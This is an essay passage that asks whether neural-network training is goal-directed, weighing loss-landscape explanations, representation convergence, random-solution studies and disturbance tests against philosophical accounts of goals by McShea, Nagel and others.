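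It is also debatable how different the Clock and Pizza algorithms are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem, the rule that a number's remainders can identify it. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 has remainders of 2 and 0 after division by 3 and 4, and 6 has remainders of 0 and 2. Adding the remainders for each divisor gives 2 and 2, which identify the answer as 2. A 59-hour clock can't be divided exactly in this way because 59 is prime, but groups of units in the networks respond to numbers at nearly regular intervals, such as about every four hours. At this level of description, Clock and Pizza networks share a method, even though their individual units behave differently.

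### Would a shared representation be better evidence of a goal?

A shared representation across seeds would be harder to explain than a shared loss. It is unsurprising that every run finds a low-loss solution, because there are many of them. But in linear networks almost all of those solutions have different similarity matrices, so something would have to select one kind of solution for the runs to share a representation.

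It need not be a goal, though. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show how the update rule could do it. They explain a theorem first published in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) about deep linear networks with fixed layers before and after them. Because stochastic gradient descent takes finite steps on random portions of the data, it behaves approximately as if it were minimising

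$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\eta\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\ell\|^2$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data and $\eta$ is the step size. Almost all the solutions with the lowest ordinary loss have unmatched representations. But for very small step sizes, those that also minimise the second term have the same representation in every layer of both networks, up to rotation and scale.

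In the small network with parameters $a$ and $b$, for example, the contradictory targets of 0 and 2 from earlier still give individual examples opposite gradients at every point of lowest loss, where $ab=1$. The average squared length of these gradients is $a^2+b^2$, which is about 9.2 at (3.02, 0.33) but only 2 at (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The second term therefore favours (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the hidden activation is the same apart from its sign.

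The theorem assumes that the targets contain random errors that do not depend on the inputs, and that both networks are at the lowest point of the modified loss. Ziyin and Chuang note that the result fails if the remaining errors depend on the input, as they surely do in a language model, and that weight decay often favours a different balance between layers. The proof therefore does not predict perfect agreement in practice, but it does show that a slight bias in the updates can produce a shared representation simply because training minimizes a slightly different loss.

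The data are at least as important. Ziyin and Chuang cite a finding that models trained on completely unrelated data do not align, and in their theorem both networks learn from transformed versions of the same inputs. Vision and language models whose representations align have different architectures but receive images and texts about the same things. Runs of one model with different seeds share the architecture, the optimizer and nearly all the data, so we can't tell from their alignment which of these is responsible. An experimenter would have to vary them one at a time to find out.

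Two random networks given the same inputs have related representations even before training. With 10,000 hidden units and suitably scaled random linear weights, the inner products of the hidden activations are within about 0.01 of those of the inputs for most pairs of inputs of length 1, whatever the seed. Such runs start close together when measured by similarity matrices, so by Kodaj's rule their final agreement would not show plasticity. The appropriate baseline is the similarity between the same networks before training, rather than the similarity after shuffling the inputs, which shows only what to expect from unrelated representations.

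Rescaling a trained network would be a better test than comparing more seeds. An experimenter could multiply some hidden activations by 10 and others by 0.1, adjust the next layer's weights to cancel the change, and continue training. The rescaling would leave the network's function and loss unchanged, so any return to the old representation would show that training restores it after a disturbance, which low loss alone does not require.

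In the small network, whether the weights return to equal values after rescaling depends on the training settings. Rescaling (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) keeps the product at 1. If every step uses both examples and there is no weight decay, the average gradient is zero and the network stays at (10, 0.1). If each step uses one example at random, $a^2-b^2$ shrinks a little at each step, and with small enough steps the network drifts back towards equal weights. Weight decay also brings it back. If the return were a sign of a goal, then changing the batch size could remove that goal.

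## If the landscape explains the match, is anything left for goal-directedness to explain?

According to the landscape reply, a very large network is almost certain to end at a low loss. This could mean that most parameter settings have a low loss, or that gradient descent reaches a low loss from most starting points. If most settings had a low loss, matching runs wouldn't be evidence of plasticity, since settings picked at random would match just as well. But if descent reaches a low loss from almost anywhere, then low loss is an attractor, and systems theorists such as Heylighen expect every goal-directed system to have one. In that case, the reply would be a description of plasticity and wouldn't count against it.

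### Is low loss common, or only easy to reach?

The seed picks a language model's starting parameters at random, and almost every seed gives a high loss before training. If most parameter settings had a low loss, most runs would start with a low loss and need no training.

However, starting parameters come from a fairly narrow distribution, so low loss could still be common elsewhere. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, sampled networks at random until they found ones that classified every training image correctly. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same positive number doesn't change the class their networks predict, so the scale of the distribution made no difference. They used two classes at a time, such as the handwritten digits 0 and 7, and at most 32 training images.

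Their baseline is a function that labels images at random. The probability that it gets all 16 images right is 1 in 65,536, and for 32 images it is about 1 in 4 billion. Random networks can do even worse when there are few images, because many tend to put every image in the same class. Searches like this become impractical long before the image set approaches the size of a normal training set.

Making the networks wider did not change the probability of a random fit, and adding layers lowered it. Even the narrowest network had enough parameters to fit any labelling of the images. Extra width gives a network more solutions, but in these experiments it evidently increased the number of non-solutions in the same proportion. The theorems about very wide networks are therefore better evidence that low loss is easy to reach than that it is common.

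In *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2022) let the parameters move only within a randomly chosen subspace, a middle case between a random guess and ordinary training. As they added dimensions to the subspace, the chance of reaching a given loss rose sharply from 0 to 1. Reaching a lower loss took more dimensions, but still far fewer than the network had parameters.

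Low loss can be very rare among parameter settings and still be easy to find, as the small network with the loss $(ab-1)^2$ shows. A random point has no chance of lying exactly on a valley floor, but descent from (3, 0) along a straight line in a random direction reaches zero loss about 87% of the time.

### Explaining a goal and explaining it away

The landscape and the goal are rival explanations only if a physical account of directed behaviour shows that it was never directed. Sommerhoff and Nagel did not believe this, and wanted to define goal-directedness in a way that allowed for a mechanical explanation. Bedau rejects their approach but grants that it avoids appealing to future causes and treating machines as people. Discovering how training reaches a low loss is therefore the kind of result Sommerhoff and Nagel would have hoped for.

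Some discoveries show that we don't need a goal to explain a result. If someone wins a raffle ten times in a row and we learn that every ticket wins a prize, we no longer need to ask how they chose their tickets. But a torpedo is still homing in on a ship even after an engineer traces how sound reaching its sensors turns its rudder. Learning that most parameter settings have a low loss would be like learning about the raffle, while learning that descent leads to a low loss from most starts is more like tracing the torpedo's circuits.

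The landscape also can't explain the match without the update rule. If a programmer reverses the sign of the updates on the loss $(\theta-3)^2$, every run moves away from 3, even though the landscape hasn't changed. So anyone who says the landscape explains the match must also be assuming a process that goes downhill.

Together, the loss and the update rule predict every step of a run. Someone who knew only that runs end at the lowest loss could still predict that a run from 10 will finish near 3, without knowing the step size. This shortcut is useful, particularly for a large network with millions of parameters that nobody could follow by hand, but it predicts nothing that the update rule doesn't. Adding a goal as another cause would explain nothing further here, and Sommerhoff and Nagel did not claim that goals were additional causes.

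### The landscape as McShea's field

McShea's account makes the conflict look even less serious, because it puts the source of direction outside the thing that moves. He holds that a goal-directed entity moves within a larger field, which guides it from different starting points and directs it back when it strays. In an example from Lee and McShea, a person in a dark room gropes along the wall for the light switch, and the shape of the wall is the field. For a bacterium swimming towards food, the field is the food's concentration gradient.

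In training, the current parameters would be the entity, and the slope of the loss at every parameter setting would be the field. The landscape reply would be like saying that the bacterium's arrival is only a fact about the food gradient. McShea could agree that the gradient directs the bacterium and still call the bacterium goal-directed.

One difference is that a food gradient exists throughout the water, whether or not a bacterium is there, whereas the computer calculates the slope of the loss only at the current parameters and doesn't store the loss at every setting. Perhaps we should count the training data, the structure of the network and the loss function as the field, since together they determine the slope everywhere and stay the same as the parameters change. The space need not be physical, as Lee and McShea treat a house with a thermostat as moving through a space of temperatures.

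A field can also be too weak to direct anything. Lee and McShea imagine a blindfolded person looking for a pizza in a large open space. Beyond ten metres, the person can't smell the pizza and moves no better than at random, even if the odour still gets stronger towards it. Training has a similar threshold. For the model $f(x)=abcx$ with a target of 1 and every parameter at 0.01, the slope in each parameter is about 0.0001. With a step size of 0.01, each update is about 0.000001. If the parameters are 16-bit numbers, adding so little to 0.01 rounds back to the same value, so the parameters never change.

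The field account does not establish that training has a goal. A marble in a bowl also moves within a larger structure that directs it from any starting point. McShea was looking for a structure that most goal-directed systems share, even if other systems have it too. If he is right, we should expect something like a landscape wherever there is a goal, but a system without a goal, such as the marble, can have one as well.

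### A definition that admits the ball

*The ground of optimization* defines optimization broadly enough to include a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, along with gradient descent, trees and teams of people building houses. It excludes billiard balls bouncing around a table, because moving one of them changes where they come to rest. It also excludes a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push.

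The target set must also be small compared with the basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the system reaches the target. A capped bottle of water doesn't qualify as an optimizing system because the water molecules start inside it and stay there. Although the universe as a whole tends towards a nearly uniform gas, it is at most an extremely weak optimizing system because almost all of its possible states are already like that. For the same reason, training wouldn't qualify if most parameter settings had a low loss. Since low loss is rare and descent reaches it, training does qualify, at least where descent also recovers from disturbances.

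One can object that passing means very little if a ball in a valley passes too. *Defining optimization*, a web page about the theory of agents, acknowledges that people are usually interested in optimization because it seems surprising or impressive, and that very simple systems with attractors are neither. It still counts attractors as optimizers and leaves the more interesting cases to the narrower concept of an agent. Nagel rejected the same solution for goals.

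The wide definition is harmless if we use it only to say that low loss is an attractor. It becomes misleading if someone shows that training is an optimizing system in this sense and then concludes that it has a goal in the ordinary sense, which most people would say the ball lacks.

*The ground of optimization* partly answers the objection by treating optimization as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom after being moved, unless a barrier across the slope stops it. A robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the ball and robot together recover from many more kinds of disturbance. Plain gradient descent resembles the ball alone, since a ridge in the landscape can trap it. Training is more like the ball with the robot when engineers watch the run and restart it if it gets stuck.

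### Measuring a training run as if it were a bacterium

Lee and McShea's measures also come in degrees, and they include a correction for chance. They define persistence as

$$P=\frac{G/N-R}{1-R}$$

where $N$ is the number of moves, $G$ is the number that bring the entity closer to the goal, and $R$ is the probability that a random move would do so. Random movement scores 0 on average, and moving closer every time scores 1. On an open line, $R$ is ½, because half of all random moves go the right way. At the edge of a grid, only one of the three available moves may lead towards the goal, in which case $R$ is ⅓.

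They tried this on *E. coli* bacteria swimming in a channel where a chemical that attracts them became more concentrated towards one end. In most of the channel, persistence was only about 0.04, which means about 52% of the moves were in the right direction. They also asked a person to find a heat source under a metal plate by touching the plate with one finger. Over short and moderate distances, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47.

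For a training run, we can count each update as a move and call it good if it lowers the loss on the full training set. The chance correction then depends strongly on the size of the update. Suppose the loss is the squared distance from a single minimum in a million dimensions. A random step lowers the loss about 31% of the time if its length is 0.1% of the distance to the minimum, but only about three times in ten million if its length is 1% of that distance.

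Suppose 60% of a run's updates lower the loss. The run's persistence would be 0.2 if $R$ were ½, about 0.42 if $R$ were 0.31, and 0.6 if $R$ were close to zero. Using ½, the value for an open line, would greatly understate how much better than chance the updates are.

If every step uses all the data and is small enough, each update lowers the loss and persistence is exactly 1. The run from (1, −1) on the loss $(ab-1)^2$ also scores 1, even though it stops at the saddle point without reaching a low loss. So would a marble rolling downhill in syrup. A score of 1 therefore shows only that each step lowers the loss, which already follows from the update rule.

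The measure of plasticity is

$$Q=\frac{1}{S}$$

where $S$ is how much longer the path becomes, on average, for each extra unit of starting distance from the goal. An entity that always goes straight to the goal scores 1. The bacteria scored 0.71 for one goal line and 0.50 for another, and the person scored 0.18. In the small network, gradient flow from (3, 0), (2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1) takes nearly the shortest path to zero loss each time, for a plasticity of about 1. So would a marble in syrup on a surface of that shape, which would make the marble more plastic than the person. Lee and McShea warn against comparing scores from such different set-ups, and this is a good illustration of why.

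Varying only the seed doesn't produce the data this measure needs. Lee and McShea point out that plasticity is impossible to measure if every path starts at the same distance from the goal, as language-model runs nearly do. The measures also require a stable relationship between the entity and its field, so if a schedule shrinks the step size, different parts of the run would have to be scored separately.

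In one or two dimensions, where even a random walk eventually reaches any goal, merely arriving is no sign of being directed. Whether this applies to training depends on how many constraints the data impose, not on how many parameters there are. If the solutions form a flat set, moving along it makes no difference, and only movement across it brings the walker closer. With $d$ independent constraints, there are $d$ such directions. If $d$ is at least 3, the chance that a continuous random walk starting at distance $\rho$ ever gets within a distance $r$ of the set is

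$$\left(\frac{r}{\rho}\right)^{d-2}$$

With one or two constraints, the walker is certain to get there eventually, even in a space of a million dimensions. If it starts at twice the required distance, its chance of getting there is 1 in 256 with ten constraints and about 1 in $3\times10^{29}$ with a hundred. Adding parameters doesn't improve its chance, which is consistent with Peleg and Hein's finding that wider networks are no easier to fit by chance. For any realistic dataset, a process that reaches a low loss is not just a random walk.

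### Are random solutions as good as trained ones?

Random settings rarely fit the training data. According to the volume hypothesis, among those that do fit, the settings that do well on new data take up much more room than those that do badly. Any method that finds a fit would then probably find one that does well on new data. If the hypothesis is right, the landscape would explain both why runs can match on their training data and why they do about equally well on new data.

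*Loss Landscapes are all you need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposed picking every parameter at random between −1 and 1, checking whether the network fitted the training data, and repeating this until one did. This method favours some solutions over others only because larger regions of parameter space are easier to hit. On pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, with between 2 and 24 training images, the resulting networks did about as well on new images as those trained with stochastic gradient descent. The number of tries needed can grow exponentially with the number of classes and examples, so for training sets of up to about a thousand images the paper used other methods without gradients, such as adding random noise to the parameters and keeping any change that lowered the loss. Networks trained with these methods also did about as well as those trained with stochastic gradient descent.

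Peleg and Hein traced the result for random guessing to how Chiang and colleagues initialized gradient descent. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and starting weights between −1 and 1, they reproduced the near-tie, with test accuracies of 83.6% for gradient descent and 82.8% for random solutions. With the smaller weights of a standard initialization, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while the random solutions were no better than before.

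Large starting weights stop training too soon. With two classes, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor $1/(1+e^{m})$, where $m$ is the network's score for an image's correct class minus its score for the other class. If $m$ is 0.5, the factor is 0.38. Multiplying one layer's weights by 40 raises $m$ to 20, and the factor drops to about 0.000000002. The network still classifies the image the same way, but the gradient is now so small that descent leaves the weights close to where they first fitted the data.

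Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the size of the training set mattered. They used networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and trained them on up to 600 images in ten classes. Guessing would never have found a fit, so they used a random walk that tracks how common each combination of training and test accuracy appears to be. The walk always accepts a move to a rarer combination, but it accepts a move to one that is a thousand times more common only one time in a thousand. It therefore spends enough time among the rare solutions for the researchers to compare how many there are at each level of test accuracy.

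The table gives test accuracy for the basic network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each figure for random solutions is the most common accuracy among settings that fit all the training images.

| Training images | Random solutions | Gradient descent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

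The gap shrank in most comparisons but did not close in any. For a deeper network on MNIST, it grew from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. The method gives only the relative numbers of solutions at different accuracies, so it can't show what share of all settings fit the data. Some walks took more than 600 hours. Networks whose weights can take only two values may also behave differently from ordinary ones.

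Work with other methods has been more favourable to the volume hypothesis. According to Pakman and colleagues, a 2026 study by Yang and others used larger training sets and found that, in many models, typical low-loss settings did at least as well on new data as highly tuned gradient descent. In 2021, Mingard and three co-authors argued that stochastic gradient descent behaves much like a Bayesian sampler, so it would find each function about as often as random sampling from the settings that fit the data. Peleg and Hein object that the approximation behind this argument requires infinitely wide networks.

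Pakman and colleagues' most important result for the argument from matching losses may be how similar their random solutions were to one another. The more training images they used, the more narrowly the test accuracies clustered around the most common value. Two random solutions would therefore have nearly the same test accuracy, although neither came from gradient descent. So a match in test accuracy between seeds is not evidence that gradient descent was aiming at that accuracy. In these experiments, gradient descent did find solutions with higher accuracy than the random ones.

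Even the similarity of random solutions may owe less to the loss function than the term "loss landscape" suggests. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the results of Chiang and colleagues hold with squared error as the loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. Ordinary networks also have bad solutions with a low loss, but random sampling seldom finds them because most weight settings compute simple functions. So the way a network turns weights into functions accounts for much of what random solutions have in common.

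### What comes back after a disturbance?

Random sampling shows how often a process with no tendency towards low loss would reach low loss anyway. To find out whether training compensates for errors, an experimenter has to disturb it. *The ground of optimization* gives the example of a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on $(x^2-2)^2$, starting from 1 with a step size of 0.001. If someone overwrites the current estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct it, and the program still reaches the same answer. Most programs would give a wrong answer or crash if disturbed this way.

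This works only for some new values of the estimate. If the estimate becomes −1, the program ends at $-\sqrt2$. If it becomes 0, the slope is zero and the program stops. If it becomes 30, each step overshoots by more than the last. After the change to −1, the loss returns to zero but the estimate never returns to $\sqrt2$, so we have to specify whether recovery means returning to the same loss or to the same estimate.

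The function may not recover either. Suppose the model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ has zero loss whenever its parameters add up to 1, and a run has reached (0.5, 0.5). Someone then increases the first parameter to 1.5. Gradient descent lowers both parameters equally and ends at (1, 0). The loss is zero again, but the output for the input $x = (1, 0)$ has changed from 0.5 to 1. The old function would return too only with something like weight decay.

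Jacobsen and colleagues found their networks that agree on the training data but differ elsewhere by using a similar disturbance, though not in ordinary training. They simulated a particle that starts at a lowest point of the loss surface and gets a kick in a random direction. Gravity pulls it downhill, and friction slows it until it stops. They proved that, under certain assumptions, it almost always stops at a minimum, and it can cross into another valley on the way.

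Peleg and Hein took random networks that already classified every training image correctly and trained them further with gradient descent. Nearly all of them improved on new images, and they finished with about the same range of test accuracies as ordinary runs. If correct classification had been the end state, further training would not have changed them. Correct classification and low loss usually arrive together, so this test is useful for separating them, and it favours low loss as what training tends towards.

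In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, most of the paired networks matched in accuracy well before their representations matched, so representations may be slower to recover. Networks seem to recover a low training loss more easily than their representations or their behavior on other inputs, although most of this evidence comes from small models and none from language-model pretraining.

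In a larger test, an experimenter could copy a half-trained language model, disturb one copy, and train both on the same remaining data. Besides comparing the losses, the experimenter could check whether the loss stays low along a straight line between the two final networks' weights, which is the criterion for a shared basin in *The Butterfly Effect*. If the copies' outputs differed as much as the outputs of two models trained from different seeds, the disturbance would have changed the learned function about as much as a new seed does.

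### Tests that could tell the explanations apart

Another test is to change the target during a run. Suppose a run on the loss $(\theta-3)^2$ has reached 3 when a programmer changes the target to 7. The loss jumps to 16, then falls to 0.18 after ten steps with a step size of 0.1. *The ground of optimization* calls this retargetability. A tiny change in the computer's memory gives the system a new target, which it then approaches just as reliably. Nobody can redirect an ordinary ball in a valley with such a small change. Engineers routinely do something similar when they fine-tune a trained network, starting from the existing parameters but changing the data.

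This does not settle whether training has a goal. One could say that the goal changed from 3 to 7, or that it was always low loss on whatever data the computer received. Both descriptions predict the same path. The landscape explanation predicts it too, because changing the data changes the landscape.

The tests in the table can all show whether low loss is common or is an attractor of the training process, but not that an attractor is also a goal. A marble in a bowl would give the same results as training in each test, if someone reshaped the bowl to change the target.

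| Test | If most settings have a low loss | If low loss is an attractor, with or without a goal | Where it has been tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick parameters at random | Most picks have a low loss | Very few do | Small image networks, where fits are rare |
| Give one run's total update to another run | The loss is usually still low | The loss is high unless the starts are alike in the ways that matter | Worked examples with one or two parameters |
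| Disturb the parameters during a run | The loss usually stays low | The loss rises, then falls again if the run stays within the basin | The square-root program; the particle with friction is a close relative |
| Change the target during a run | The loss is usually low on the new target at once | The loss rises, then falls towards a new low | Worked examples; fine-tuning is a close relative |
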